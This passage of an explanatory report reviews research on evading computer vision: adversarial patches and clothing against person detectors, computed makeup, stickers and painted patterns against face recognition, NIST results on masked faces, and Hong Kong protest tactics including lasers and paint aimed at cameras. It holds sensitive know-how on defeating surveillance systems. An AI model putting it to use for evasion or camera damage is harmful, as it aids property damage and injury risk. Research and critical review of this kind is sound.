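- **Varied images.** The computer crops, mirrors and slightly rotates the photographs and shifts their colours, but only as far as they still look natural.
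- **A randomly altered detector.** Many detectors consist of blocks that each add a correction *F*(*z*) to their input *z*. T-SEA replaces this with *z* + (β + α − βα) · *F*(*z*), where β is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α is a random number between 0 and 2. If β is 1, the bracket equals 1 and the block works normally. If β is 0, the bracket equals α, and the correction can be anything from absent to doubled. The pattern thus faces a slightly different detector each time.
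- **A partly covered patch.** Nine times out of ten, a grey square hides a random part of the pattern, so the search cannot rely on one small area.

With YOLOv5 as the surrogate, the average AP of the other seven detectors fell from 48.25% to 42.42% with varied images, 39.40% with the altered detector and 32.54% with the covered patch. All three combined lowered it to 19.59%. Varied images alone made the patch weaker against YOLOv5 itself, whose AP rose from 13.39% to 18.47%. A pattern that depends less on its surrogate's quirks should lose some of its effect on the surrogate while working better on other detectors.

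It is less clear how much of the gain comes from these three measures. Huang and colleagues also adjusted the schedule of the search and made the patch smaller during training. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, these adjustments alone cut the average on the other detectors from 36.46% to 16.59%, and the three measures then brought it to 9.16%, so almost three quarters of the improvement came from the adjustments. The YOLOv5 breakdown supposedly starts from the adjusted version, but its starting values are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for the unadjusted method. The theory is also limited, because its bound covers only new cases from the same source as the training cases, and an altered YOLOv5 is still closely related to the original.

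Cao and colleagues changed the loss that the search minimizes. The basic loss lowers only a detection score. They multiply that score by the box's overlap with the real person, so the search also penalizes boxes that are in the right place. Their full method, which also pads some training photographs to make people look smaller, was much better than T-SEA at hiding someone completely. With patches made for YOLOv2, Faster R-CNN missed at least one person entirely in 47.46% of images, compared with 26.03% for T-SEA.

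TriPatch, by Yan and colleagues, adds up separate terms:

*L* = λ_det · *L*_det + λ_iou · *L*_iou + λ_nms · *L*_nms + λ_app · *L*_app

*L*_det is the average score of the person boxes above a threshold, and *L*_iou weights each score by the box's overlap with a real person. *L*_app keeps brightness, contrast and smoothness in a printable range. The idea is that a detector can compensate for damage to one stage but not to all of them. *L*_nms rewards less overlap between boxes. For each pair of high-scoring boxes, it multiplies the two scores by log(1 + e^*u*), where *u* is their overlap minus the threshold at which the detector deletes duplicates. With a threshold of 0.5, two boxes that each score 0.8 and have an overlap of 0.9 contribute 0.58. Reducing the overlap to 0.1 lowers this to 0.33, while halving both scores instead lowers it to 0.15. Against a detector such as YOLOv10, which does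 not need to delete duplicates, the term can help only by lowering scores.

### The choice of surrogate

The T-SEA results show how much a patch's strength depends on the surrogate. All values are the remaining AP, so a lower value means a stronger patch.

| Surrogate | AP left on the surrogate | Average AP left on the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 1.73% | 9.16% |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.08% | 10.91% |
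| YOLOv4 | 4.22% | 14.18% |
| SSD | 5.13% | 19.29% |
| YOLOv5 | 1.37% | 19.59% |
| YOLOv3 | 5.76% | 40.28% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 4.11% | 42.35% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 0.51% | 47.93% |

How well a patch works against the surrogate, the detector it was trained on, is a poor guide to how well it works against other detectors. The patch trained on YOLOv3-tiny was the most effective against its own detector but the least effective against others. The patches trained on the two slimmed-down "tiny" detectors transferred worst.

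The Fraunhofer study found the same effect of size in newer detectors. Bayer and colleagues computed ten patches on each of 28 real-time detectors from the YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR families. They followed the procedure of Thys and colleagues and tested every patch digitally on every detector, using two sets of photographs. Within a family, patches from larger networks usually transferred better. The best patches came from the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models, which were also the hardest to fool with patches from other families. The study does not establish why size helps. Perhaps a large network uses more cues, so a pattern has to disturb more of them.

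Patches computed on YOLO-NAS, the transformer RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred poorly, probably because the search, which ran with nearly the same settings for every detector, failed to find a strong pattern on these models. Patches from most other families damaged YOLO-NAS more than its own patches did, and the same was true of RT-DETR. Transformers do seem to share weaknesses with other detectors, since AdvReal's printed patterns computed on Deformable DETR, also a transformer, hid the wearer from YOLOv5 in 86% to 92% of images in good light.

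Yan and colleagues published a similar table for TriPatch, with eight detectors as both surrogates and targets. Its header labels the rows as targets and the columns as surrogates, but the text describes the reverse. If the header is right, the patch made using YOLOv2 left all eight detectors with an AP of 1.15% or less on the INRIA photographs, a standard set of pedestrian images, and worked better on most of the other detectors than on YOLOv2 itself. If the text is right, every patch fooled YOLOv2 easily.

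The figures allow a rough check of which reading is right, because a patch made on the target detector should normally beat patches made on others. On INRIA, this holds for five of the eight targets if the text is right, but for only one if the header is right. On MS-COCO, it holds for six of the eight under either reading, so those figures don't help decide between them. If the text is right, patches made on other detectors left Faster R-CNN at 32% to 44% on INRIA and YOLOv9 at 15% to 26%.

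The diagonal values, where surrogate and target are the same detector, mean the same thing under either reading. They range from 0.89% for YOLOv2 to 28.40% for Faster R-CNN on INRIA, and from 0.40% for YOLOv3-tiny to 11.25% for YOLOv4 on MS-COCO. All eight values are lower on MS-COCO, although the paper's text describes the attack as generally more effective on INRIA. The paper also uses these values for TriPatch in its comparison with rival methods, so its claim to beat T-SEA there applies to known targets, not to transfer. That claim also depends on whose T-SEA results are used. Yan and colleagues report that T-SEA left Faster R-CNN with 31.16%, whereas Huang and colleagues measured 3.08% when they computed the patch on that detector. Differences in image size and other settings may explain some of this gap.

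### Older patterns against newer detectors

AdvReal compared its pattern with older ones in a digital experiment that rendered clothed human figures into photographs of street traffic at distances of 1 to 4 m. Against YOLOv12, a detector from 2025, its average attack success rate (ASR) was 70.13%, compared with 21.65% for T-SEA and 19.70% for AdvTexture, the repeating cloth pattern. The paper's abstract attributes the 70.13% to physical scenarios, but its physical results for YOLOv12 are example pictures.

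The surrogate was YOLOv2, which dates from 2017. The rival patterns came from YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN.

| Pattern | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white patch | 1.08% | 0.43% | 2.60% | 1.95% | 2.60% |
| Cardboard patch, Thys and colleagues | 33.55% | 3.46% | 51.52% | 42.64% | 16.45% |
| AdvTexture | 55.63% | 75.11% | 69.05% | 28.35% | 19.70% |
| T-SEA | 61.90% | 38.10% | 50.65% | 39.39% | 21.65% |
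| AdvReal | 89.39% | 77.92% | 74.46% | 67.32% | 70.13% |

The older patterns lose most of their effect on YOLOv12. The age of the surrogate detector cannot explain this, since AdvReal's pattern was also made using YOLOv2 and lost much less. The difference must come from how the researchers computed or tested the patterns. AdvReal optimises on flat photographs and three-dimensional clothed figures together, with realistic folds and with lighting matched to the background. It also uses a randomly altered detector, as T-SEA does. But the test figures came from the same kind of rendering, which favoured AdvReal's pattern because it was the only one optimised on such figures.

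There are two more reasons to be cautious about these results. First, the paper lists a computing load of 6.5 for YOLOv12 and 193.89 for YOLOv3, so the test used a small version of YOLOv12. In the Fraunhofer study, resistance to patches from other families depended on the network being large enough. Second, the paper's tables give different figures for T-SEA's success against YOLOv2, 61.90% in one and 38.10% in another, apparently at the same overlap threshold.

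In the physical test, where people wore printed shirts and trousers in front of a YOLOv5 detector, most of the gap disappeared. In good light, AdvReal's YOLOv2 pattern succeeded in 81%, 93% and 97% of images at 2, 3 and 4 m, and T-SEA in 84%, 94% and 81%. In poor light at 4 m, T-SEA succeeded in 98% and AdvReal's YOLOv2 pattern in 34%. Each percentage comes from roughly 37 images, and the results do not include ordinary clothes. They do not show that T-SEA fails on real cloth, at least against YOLOv5, which dates from 2020.

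Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) had no pattern of their own to promote, so their benchmark, *PADetBench*, offers a more independent comparison. They loaded existing patterns into CARLA, a simulator for self-driving cars, and tested each on 48 detectors under the same weather, light, distance and camera angle. The more than 8,000 evaluations covered patterns for vehicles as well as for people. They define ASR as the share of a detector's recall that is lost because of the pattern.

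Most of the 13 attacks on person detection stayed below 20%, and AdvTexture was the strongest. Attacks on vehicle detection did better, probably because their designers had optimised them on three-dimensional models, and one exceeded 70%. Recent detectors, including several YOLO versions and the transformer DDQ, were often harder to fool, but detectors that were more accurate on ordinary images were not reliably more resistant to patterns.

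Lian and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and those in the original papers to newer detectors and to harsher, more varied viewing conditions. Both changed at once, so the benchmark's overall average does not show how much each contributed. The benchmark leaves out T-SEA and predates AdvReal, so its low figures apply to an older group of patterns, mostly flat patches optimised for a frontal view.

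### From public models to closed products

All these tests used detectors that researchers can run on their own computers, and none used a closed commercial product. A minority of the detectors were transformers (eight of the 48 in PADetBench, for example), and Huang and colleagues note that T-SEA's random alteration of the detector does not carry over directly to transformers. None of the studies tested open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever object a user describes in words, or vision-language models, which answer questions about an image.

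Researchers running "black-box" tests still had more information than a person facing a commercial camera. Their search did not use the target's internals, but they had the target at hand, knew what it was and could run thousands of trials. They could also try eight surrogates and see which worked best. A person facing a commercial camera has to choose a surrogate without such feedback, and in the T-SEA experiments between 9% and 48% of AP remained, depending on the surrogate.

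A vendor might retrain a public detector on its own footage. The product would then keep much of the original's architecture and perhaps many of its weaknesses. If the vendor instead trained a new design on private images, the finding by Staff and colleagues would suggest weaker transfer. Outsiders usually can't tell which the vendor did. They also don't know the threshold, or how far the software shrinks the picture before detecting people.

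Even an attacker who guessed the detector correctly would have trouble with unfamiliar footage. Huang and colleagues took the patch they had computed on YOLOv5 with INRIA photographs and applied it digitally to 559 security-camera images. The patch had lowered YOLOv5's AP to 1.37% on INRIA, but lowered it only to 38.71% on the security footage, where the older cardboard-patch method lowered it slightly further. The average AP for the other detectors, however, stayed close to 20%.

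## Makeup, glasses and stickers against face recognition

Face recognition can work without a person detector, so someone in adversarial clothing may need a separate disguise for the face. The best-known early attempt is CV Dazzle, short for "computer vision dazzle", which the American artist Adam Harvey developed in 2010 as part of his master's thesis at New York University. The name recalls British warships of the First World War, whose high-contrast stripes and angles made their course and speed hard to judge. Harvey used bright makeup and unusual hairstyles to similar effect.

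### Face paint against old and new detectors

Harvey aimed CV Dazzle at face detection, the step before identification. Older face detectors relied on hand-chosen features (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, 2025). The most widely used was the Viola–Jones detector of 2001, and Harvey designed his first looks against it. The detector compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, because the eyes, for example, are usually darker than the cheeks below them. It makes these comparisons in stages and rejects a region as soon as it fails one.

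Suppose one stage of the detector only checks that the cheeks are at least 30 brightness levels lighter than the eyes. A bare face whose cheeks average 140 and whose eyes average 90 passes. A black triangle painted across the cheeks lowers their average to 100, only 10 above the eyes, so the detector discards the face without running the remaining tests.

Modern face detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of photographs, including faces in shadow, in makeup and behind glasses. They combine evidence from the whole face, so they depend less on any single contrast. Ma and colleagues stuck squares with ten kinds of random texture on people's cheeks and found that none prevented detection.

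Four artists in London continued the technique through the Dazzle Club, which they founded in August 2019 after news that the King's Cross district had quietly tested live face recognition. The club held monthly silent walks with painted faces, and 19 people joined one in Shoreditch, according to an Associated Press story carried by TRT World. The founders checked their designs with the face detection in their phone cameras, and if no square appeared around a face, they considered it hidden. Bold paint can still defeat some detectors, but a surveillance camera may use a different detector from a phone, and it films people from above and from the side for many frames.

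The actor Richa Chadha posted a makeup tutorial on X on 11 October 2026, advising Indian protesters to draw extra eyes and lips, paint camouflage on their skin and cover their eyebrows with concealer. The Indian Express pointed out that such makeup makes people highly conspicuous to human eyes, as Harvey's designs do. An extra eye might also help a modern detector find a face, as the face-like patch by Yang and colleagues attracted detections.

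### Frames and stickers that move the embedding

A computed attack starts from the wearer's stored photograph and searches for a pattern that moves the new embedding away from the stored one. Sharif and colleagues printed such patterns on eyeglass frames in 2016. Zheng, Fan and colleagues note in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) that the frames were aimed at small models that could recognize at most 143 people. Such a model gives every known person a score, so the attack only has to raise somebody else's score above the wearer's. According to Zheng and colleagues, the frames fail against current models, which compare embeddings.

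The same limitation applies to the makeup attack in *Real-World Adversarial Examples Involving Makeup Application* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2021). The attackers had full access to the model's internals, and the model could recognise only eight laboratory colleagues. It never recognised the wearer as himself when he had full-face makeup applied by hand. The paper's text also gives the attack an accuracy of 84%, but a caption describes this figure as the rate at which the model recognised the attacker as himself.

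Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, were among the first to attack a large embedding model, ArcFace, in the physical world. They used a rectangular paper sticker on a hat and had full access to the model. Their search lowers

*L* = cos(*e*_x, *e*_a) + λ · *L*_tv

where *e*_x is the embedding of the face with the sticker, *e*_a the embedding of the stored photograph, and *L*_tv the smoothness term familiar from printed patches. During the search, the computer bends the sticker into a parabola and tilts it, as happens when paper goes onto a hat, and varies the bend and tilt slightly.

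Ten people aged 5 to 36 each wore a printed sticker made for them. In most cases the sticker lowered the similarity score by more than 0.5 compared with a plain hat, and only one wearer scored above 0.2. Komkov and Petiushko gave no success rate because it would depend on the threshold. They cite thresholds for ArcFace from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false matches the operator accepts. Nine of the ten wearers would not have been matched at any of these thresholds.

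The sticker worked better the closer it sat to the eyes, and the finished patterns resembled raised eyebrows. Komkov and Petiushko relate this to research that found eyebrows to be the most important feature when humans recognise faces. Chadha's advice to conceal the eyebrows may therefore have some basis, although a model can still use the rest of the face.

Zheng and colleagues moved the sticker from the hat to the forehead. Their method, PadvFace, corrects for the way printers and cameras change colours, and it also changes the order in which the search deals with difficult conditions. Each simulated condition, such as a tilted head or dim light, gets the weight

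*p* = 1 − *L* ÷ λ

where *L* is the loss under that condition and λ grows during the search. With λ at 0.8, an easy condition with a loss of 0.2 has a weight of 0.75 and a hard one with a loss of 0.6 has 0.25. When λ reaches 2, the weights are 0.9 and 0.7. The search thus begins with easy cases and gradually takes on the hard ones, whereas the walking outfit by Zhou and colleagues gave the hardest frames the most weight throughout.

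Ten people wore the stickers half a metre from a camera that moved up to five degrees to either side. Their average similarity fell from 0.92 without a sticker to 0.31 with PadvFace and 0.38 with AdvHat. The fall of 0.54 for AdvHat agrees with the original paper, but similarity started very high in this test, so more of it remained. At the lowest threshold that Komkov and Petiushko cite, 0.328, an average of about seven of the ten people would have gone unrecognised with PadvFace and three with AdvHat. At the highest threshold, all ten would have with either sticker. Without any sticker, a sad expression lowered one person's similarity from 0.83 to 0.66.

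Zheng and colleagues also tested the stickers on other models, but only for impersonation. On ArcFace, the model used to compute the stickers, PadvFace raised the average similarity to the chosen victim from 0.09 to 0.30. On three other models, it rose by 0.08 to 0.12, roughly half as much. They didn't report how well the stickers hide the wearer from other models, which someone facing an unknown camera would need to know.

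Adv-Makeup, another method from 2021, was meant to solve this problem with a small area of computed eye shadow. In a later digital test on celebrity portraits, it succeeded against the recognition model FaceNet in only 11.68% of cases, according to *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2023). That paper promotes a rival method, but it plausibly attributes the low rate to eye shadow covering too little of the face to defeat a strong model.

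### The Ben-Gurion makeup study

In its physical version, Adv-Makeup was a printed patch stuck around the eye, which an airport guard might well notice. Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, used real cosmetics in everyday colours. Their team, from Ben-Gurion University in Israel and the electronics company NEC, designed the makeup separately for each person:

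1. Compute a heatmap of the parts of the face that most influence FaceNet, the surrogate model.
2. Add digital makeup to those parts with YouCam Makeup, an ordinary virtual makeup tool.
3. Test the edited photograph on the surrogate, and repeat the first two steps until the surrogate no longer recognises the person.
4. Have a makeup artist copy the result onto the real face.

The target was a different model, ArcFace. Ten men and ten women aged 20 to 28 took part, and the researchers put two frontal photographs of each on a watchlist. Each participant walked down a corridor past two cameras three times: without makeup, with random makeup and with the computed makeup. The random makeup was at least as intense as the computed kind, so the amount of colour alone could not explain a difference between them. The figures below show how often the system recognised the participant, as a share of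 the frames in which it detected their face.

| Participants | No makeup | Random makeup | Computed makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
| All | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

The system failed to recognise even bare faces in more than half of these frames. Poor image quality is a likely reason. The detector accepted faces as small as 15 by 15 pixels, far too small for the systems that British Transport Police describe. The participants were also walking, and the cameras filmed them from angles that the frontal watchlist photographs didn't show.

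The system raised an alert after seven recognised frames, so even a low recognition rate per frame was enough to catch people. The percentages for individual participants imply that a walk produced very roughly a hundred frames with a detected face, so a typical participant was recognised in dozens of frames without makeup and in about a single frame with computed makeup. But one participant's results with computed makeup fit six recognised frames out of 115, one short of an alert.

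Random makeup had much less predictable effects. It lowered one participant's rate from 34.74% to 4.39%, probably enough to avoid an alert, but another participant's rate rose from 49.52% to 54.46%. An improvised design may therefore work, but the wearer has no way of knowing whether it does.

The university's website advertises a success rate "as high as 98 percent" against "some systems", a claim that The Indian Express quotes. The figure presumably comes from the 98.78% of frames in which the system didn't recognise people wearing computed makeup. But the system also didn't recognise people in 52.43% of frames when they wore no makeup, and in 66.27% when they wore random makeup. It would be fairer to say that computed makeup lowered the recognition rate by about 97% relative to no makeup. The corridor test covered only one recognition model, so "some systems" is also too broad for the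 physical result.

The black-box claim may be flawed. The paper names FaceNet as the surrogate and ArcFace as the target nearly everywhere, but it calls ArcFace the surrogate when describing how the makeup was designed. This may be a slip. If it isn't, the researchers kept adding makeup until ArcFace itself failed, and the study provides little evidence about whether the attack transfers to an unknown model.

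### One painted pattern for everyone

Few protesters have access to both a makeup artist and a personal heatmap. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for a single painted pattern that would work on any face. Their patterns are stripes or chevrons, and the computer adjusts only the width, angle and colours. This allows far fewer designs than choosing every pixel of a sticker, but people can paint them by hand in 5 to 10 minutes.

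The University of Luxembourg researchers optimised each pattern on one recognition model, rather than using ensemble training, and then selected the patterns that also worked well on others. On digitally painted photographs, accuracy depended more on the model under attack than on the one used to make the pattern. Chevrons in freely chosen colours reduced FaceNet's accuracy to between 0.6% and 15.2%, depending on which of four models they were made on. The same chevrons reduced the accuracy of IResNet50, a larger network, only to between 53.0% and 82.8%. Patterns optimised on the model under attack weren't always the most effective. Chevrons optimised on FaceNet reduced the accuracy of TransFace, a transformer, to 36.4%, while those optimised on TransFace itself reduced it only to 46.6%.

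The human trial gave much weaker results. Three painters applied a random pattern and two optimised ones to 20 people, and the researchers took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances. They then tested ten recognition models on matching photographs of the same person. The table shows the results for seven models and the average for all ten.

| Recognition model | No paint | Random pattern | Best optimised pattern |
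|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| IResNet100 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| TransFace | 100.0% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| SwinFace | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| EdgeFace | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The pattern defeated the two FaceNet models about half the time, but the three transformers at the bottom of the table still recognised more than 90% of the painted faces. An average over ten models is therefore a poor guide to how any particular camera would perform. Before the trial, Borsukiewicz and colleagues had tested the same pattern on photographs, using an AI image generator to add the paint. Accuracy on those images fell to 26.2%, so the simulation greatly exaggerated the effect, although it ranked the patterns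 correctly.

Image quality probably explains part of why makeup nearly abolished recognition in the Ben-Gurion corridor when bold chevrons left 80% accuracy. If paint lowers the similarity score by 0.2 and the threshold for a match is 0.4, a sharp photograph falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and still matches, but a blurred frame from a corridor falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and doesn't. The Luxembourg photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and paint often lowered the similarity without taking it below the threshold. Makeup should therefore work better against a poor camera than a good one.

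The digital version of the Ben-Gurion makeup defeated ArcFace on clear frontal photographs of all 20 participants, so image quality can't explain everything. Fitting the makeup to each face probably helped a great deal. But if Guetta and colleagues used ArcFace to decide when to stop adding makeup, the perfect digital score was guaranteed. A trial of personal and general patterns on the same faces, cameras and models would separate the effect of fitting from that of image quality.

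Several participants in Luxembourg also reported that Face ID wouldn't unlock their phones while they wore an optimised pattern, though the researchers didn't measure how often this happened. They suspect that Face ID uses a strict matching threshold, since letting a stranger into a phone is a serious error, and a strict threshold makes dodging easier. They argue that a search through a very large database would need a similarly strict threshold and might be easier to evade than their own test. A police watchlist of a few thousand faces allows a looser one. Face ID also measures the face with infrared light, so it is a poor stand-in for a street camera.

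### Preventing the software from finding the face

Ma and colleagues attacked face detection instead of recognition, using two printed 5 by 6 cm patches, one on each cheek. They computed each wearer's patterns from eight photographs taken at different distances, angles and light levels, targeting three public face detectors at once.

Most attacks lower the detector's score directly. Ma and colleagues instead used heatmaps of the image areas that contributed most to the score. On an ordinary photograph, these areas lie on the face. The search combines the heatmaps of the three detectors into one and reduces its variance, which measures how unevenly the values are spread. In a flat heatmap, no part of the image stands out as a face. At a distance of 60 cm, adding a second detector raised the success rate by 40%, and adding a third raised it by 12%.

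The patches then hid faces from detectors that had not been used in the search. Against research detectors, they worked in up to 97.5% of images at 60 cm. Ma and colleagues also filmed people who moved their heads and changed expression. The detector found the face in all 647 frames without patches, but with patches it found the face in 3 of 575 frames at 30 cm, 11 of 645 at 60 cm and 19 of 352 at 90 cm.

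The detector found a face in 0.5% of frames with the camera 30 cm away and in 5.4% at 90 cm. Most surveillance cameras are several metres from the people they film, and the researchers didn't test the patches at that range. A few detected frames may also be enough to identify someone, since the Ben-Gurion system needed only seven recognised frames to raise an alert. Patches on both cheeks would presumably make recognition harder, though, even when the detector found the face.

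Results on six newer face detectors varied. For three, confidence in the patched face rose steadily with distance. Two, YOLO8Face and DBFace, showed some resistance in good light but not in the dark. UltraFace couldn't find faces in the dark even without patches, so its failure there can't be attributed to the attack. Smaller patches quickly lost their effect, which makes it difficult to also hide the pattern from human observers. Ma and colleagues suggest printing it on a medical mask.

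### Tests on products in use

Ma and colleagues tested their patches on more everyday products than most researchers do. The patches hid faces from the camera apps of four phones and a Windows laptop, from the photo app B612, and from the face payment function of Alipay, a widely used Chinese payment app. Alipay reported no face with the computed patches, but with random patches it still found the face and prompted the user to adjust its angle. For these products, the paper shows example pictures and describes the results as consistent across testers but gives no success rates.

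The tests also included one commercial surveillance camera, of a type that many buildings installed during the COVID-19 pandemic to check visitors' temperatures. It didn't detect the patched face, and its temperature sensor then stopped working. This may not help an intruder, because a building may refuse entry to visitors without a temperature reading. Similarly, people can't use face payment if the system doesn't detect their face. Hiding from detection helps most where people can pass without being detected, such as on a street.

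Researchers have tested these attacks more often on commercial recognition services than on live cameras. In their survey of 40 physical attacks on face recognition, Wang and colleagues list experiments on online services from Face++, Aliyun, Microsoft, Clarifai, Baidu and Tencent, and on the face unlock functions of an iPhone 11, a Samsung Galaxy S10 and a Xiaomi phone. To test an online service, researchers typically photograph a person wearing the glasses, sticker or mask and submit the picture. This checks whether the attack transfers to an unknown commercial model, but the researchers choose the photograph and the service returns a result. A person walking past a street camera gets one attempt, in whatever light and at whatever angle the camera captures them.

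Wang and colleagues describe making attacks transfer to confidential systems in actual use as an unsolved problem. None of the studies discussed here tested a police system such as those in London or Delhi. British Transport Police could do this in their volunteer tests for missed matches, by having each volunteer walk past once with a bare face, once in random makeup and once in computed makeup. This would show how much protection the makeup gives against the force's own system.

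## Face coverings, lasers and infrared light at protests

The most common methods at protests are simpler than stickers and computed makeup, which have to mislead a particular recognition model. A mask or an umbrella hides part of the scene from the camera, and a strong light can destroy part of the image before any software receives it.

These methods therefore depend less on which model is used. A vendor can retrain a model so that a known sticker no longer works against it, but retraining cannot recover a mouth and chin that the camera did not capture. The appearance of an opaque covering also matters much less. Models still differ in how well they use the visible part of the face, so two systems can give very different results for the same mask.

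### Masked faces in NIST's tests

The largest measurements of how masks affect face recognition come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, July 2020) gives results for 89 algorithms from before mid-March 2020, whose developers had not expected a test on masked faces. The test used 6.2 million US immigration and border control photographs of a million people. Each trial compared an unmasked application photograph with a border photograph on which a computer had drawn a plain mask.

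The software checked whether the two photographs showed the same person, with its threshold set to wrongly accept at most one impostor in 100,000. The error rate is the share of same-person pairs that it failed to match, so a higher rate is better for someone trying to avoid recognition.

Four months later, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March.

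| | July 2020 report | November 2020 report |
|---|---|---|
| Best algorithms, no mask | about 0.3% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Best algorithms, masked | about 5% with the largest mask | 2.4% to 5% |
| Some others with under 1% error on bare faces, masked | 20% to 50% | 10% to 40% |
| Median increase, mask below the nose | 10 times | 6 times |
| Median increase, typical position | 25 times | 20 times |
| Median increase, mask up to near the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |
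| Wide mask compared with a round one | about 2 times the errors | about 1.5 times the errors |

If its errors grew by the median factors in the July report, an algorithm that fails on 0.5% of bare faces would fail on 5% of people whose mask leaves the nose free, 12.5% with a mask in the typical position and 18% with one that reaches nearly to the eyes. The largest masks hid about 70% of the face, and the best algorithms still matched 95% of people wearing them. Black and red masks tended to cause more errors than white and light-blue ones, but NIST did not investigate why.

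The median error on masked faces was about 25% lower for the newer algorithms. Some developers improved far more. *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (2020), a talk by the same NIST team, includes one developer whose error on masked faces fell from 43% with software from before March 2020 to 5% with a version from July.

The leading algorithms improved much less. The talk also cites an algorithm from before mid-March whose error rose only from 0.4% to 2.4% under a typical mask, which already matched the best result in the November report. Most of the progress in 2020 therefore came from developers who had been behind. NIST did not know which algorithms were designed for masks or, according to its news release *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, which were in commercial products. A camera still running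 the older version would have kept the 43% error rate.

The November report sketches how software can cope with masks:

1. Check whether the face is wearing a mask.
2. If it is bare, compute one set of features from the whole face and another from the area around the eyes.
3. If it is masked, use only the area around the eyes.
4. Compare whole faces when both photographs are bare, and eye areas otherwise.

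When the faces in both photographs were masked, most algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often than when only one was masked, at the same threshold. Software from two developers, Idemia and Pensees, largely avoided this problem. If police put a picture of a masked suspect on a watchlist after a protest and then scan a masked crowd, the software may flag many more innocent people unless somebody raises the threshold.

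By December 2023, the best algorithm in NIST's continuing test failed to match 0.60% of masked travellers to their own photographs, compared with 0.13% of unmasked ones, according to Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*. Masks therefore still made misses more than four times as frequent. Neurotechnology is a vendor whose own algorithm came third in the masked test, with 0.75%. Its page gives the permitted rate of false matches as 0.0001%, ten times stricter than in the 2020 reports. If this is right, the fall from 2.4% to 0.60% understates the improvement, because a stricter limit normally causes more misses.

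### From border photographs to street cameras

NIST drew its masks on finished photographs, so they fitted every face and could not affect the camera. The US Department of Homeland Security used real masks in a test in autumn 2020, when 582 volunteers walked one at a time through a site that roughly simulated an airport, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*. The volunteers wore a variety of masks, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers* (2021). The best system identified 96% of the masked volunteers. The median system identified 77%, compared with 93% without masks, Biometric Update later reported.

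Some of this loss may have occurred before the recognition model had a usable picture. A mask changes the contrast around the face, especially with a bright white mask on dark skin. Many cameras also adjust their exposure automatically, and a black mask may cause them to brighten the image until the skin around the eyes loses detail. NIST's drawn masks could not reveal this problem. In the department's 2021 round, which had 601 participants and 50 combinations of cameras and algorithms, about one error in four occurred during matching, according to Biometric Update. Most occurred while the system was taking the photograph, so a better recognition model would not have prevented them.

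Recognising people with police cameras is harder than either test. The border photographs had an average of 38 pixels between the eyes, within the range that British Transport Police give for live systems, but most of the travellers were looking at the camera. Searching a watchlist also requires a stricter setting. At NIST's setting of one false match per 100,000 comparisons, a watchlist of 5,000 people would produce a false alert for roughly one passer-by in 20. The National Physical Laboratory's tests suggested a rate of one false alert per 6,000 faces. For the same watchlist, that rate would require about one false match per 30 million comparisons, some 300 times stricter than NIST's setting (assuming that comparisons are independent). A police system would therefore probably miss more masked faces than the same algorithm does in NIST's table.

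NIST also left the eyes uncovered in every test and used only plain-coloured masks, so its results don't cover masks with patterns meant to defeat face recognition. Its reports mention a suggestion the agency received that a person who always wears the same distinctive mask may become easier to recognise by the mask itself. Goggles or a helmet visor over the eyes would hide the area that mask-tolerant software relies on, and many people in Hong Kong wore more than a surgical mask.

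### What protesters in Hong Kong used

Hong Kong police began treating every protest in 2019 as an illegal assembly, which could bring a sentence of up to ten years, according to Privacy International's *Facial recognition increases risk for Hong Kong street protesters*. If officers couldn't reach someone in the crowd, they might still identify that person from pictures and make an arrest later. Protesters wore masks, balaclavas, gas masks and helmets until a ban on masks gave police grounds to charge them on the spot.

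Protesters also carried umbrellas, which blocked security cameras, gave some protection from tear gas and hid people who were painting slogans or unscrewing railings, according to CNN's *Why protests are becoming increasingly faceless* (2019). An umbrella can hide a group from a camera on one side, whatever software the camera uses, but not from cameras on other sides. They also used new SIM cards and single-journey subway tickets, because a phone or a registered travel card can place someone at a protest without a picture of their face.

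Some participants in a violent Sunday demonstration shone laser pointers at police cameras and spray-painted the lenses of surveillance cameras, according to a newspaper report in the Information Professionals Association's *In Hong Kong Protests, Faces Become Weapons*. Fortune (2019) reported in October that cameras in subway stations and other public places were often blacked out with paint, smashed or hanging from their wires after a night of protest.

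Protesters used lasers for several purposes, including avoiding face recognition. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that they used the beams to block the vision of officers on the front line. On 6 August, police arrested Keith Fong, the president of a university students' union, after he bought ten laser pointers. His union said he wanted them for stargazing. The next day, a police officer burned a sheet of paper with one of the pointers at short range in front of reporters. Steve Li, a senior superintendent, said such devices could injure eyes and skin and damage cameras. He said they would do much less damage at long distances, but that he was no expert.

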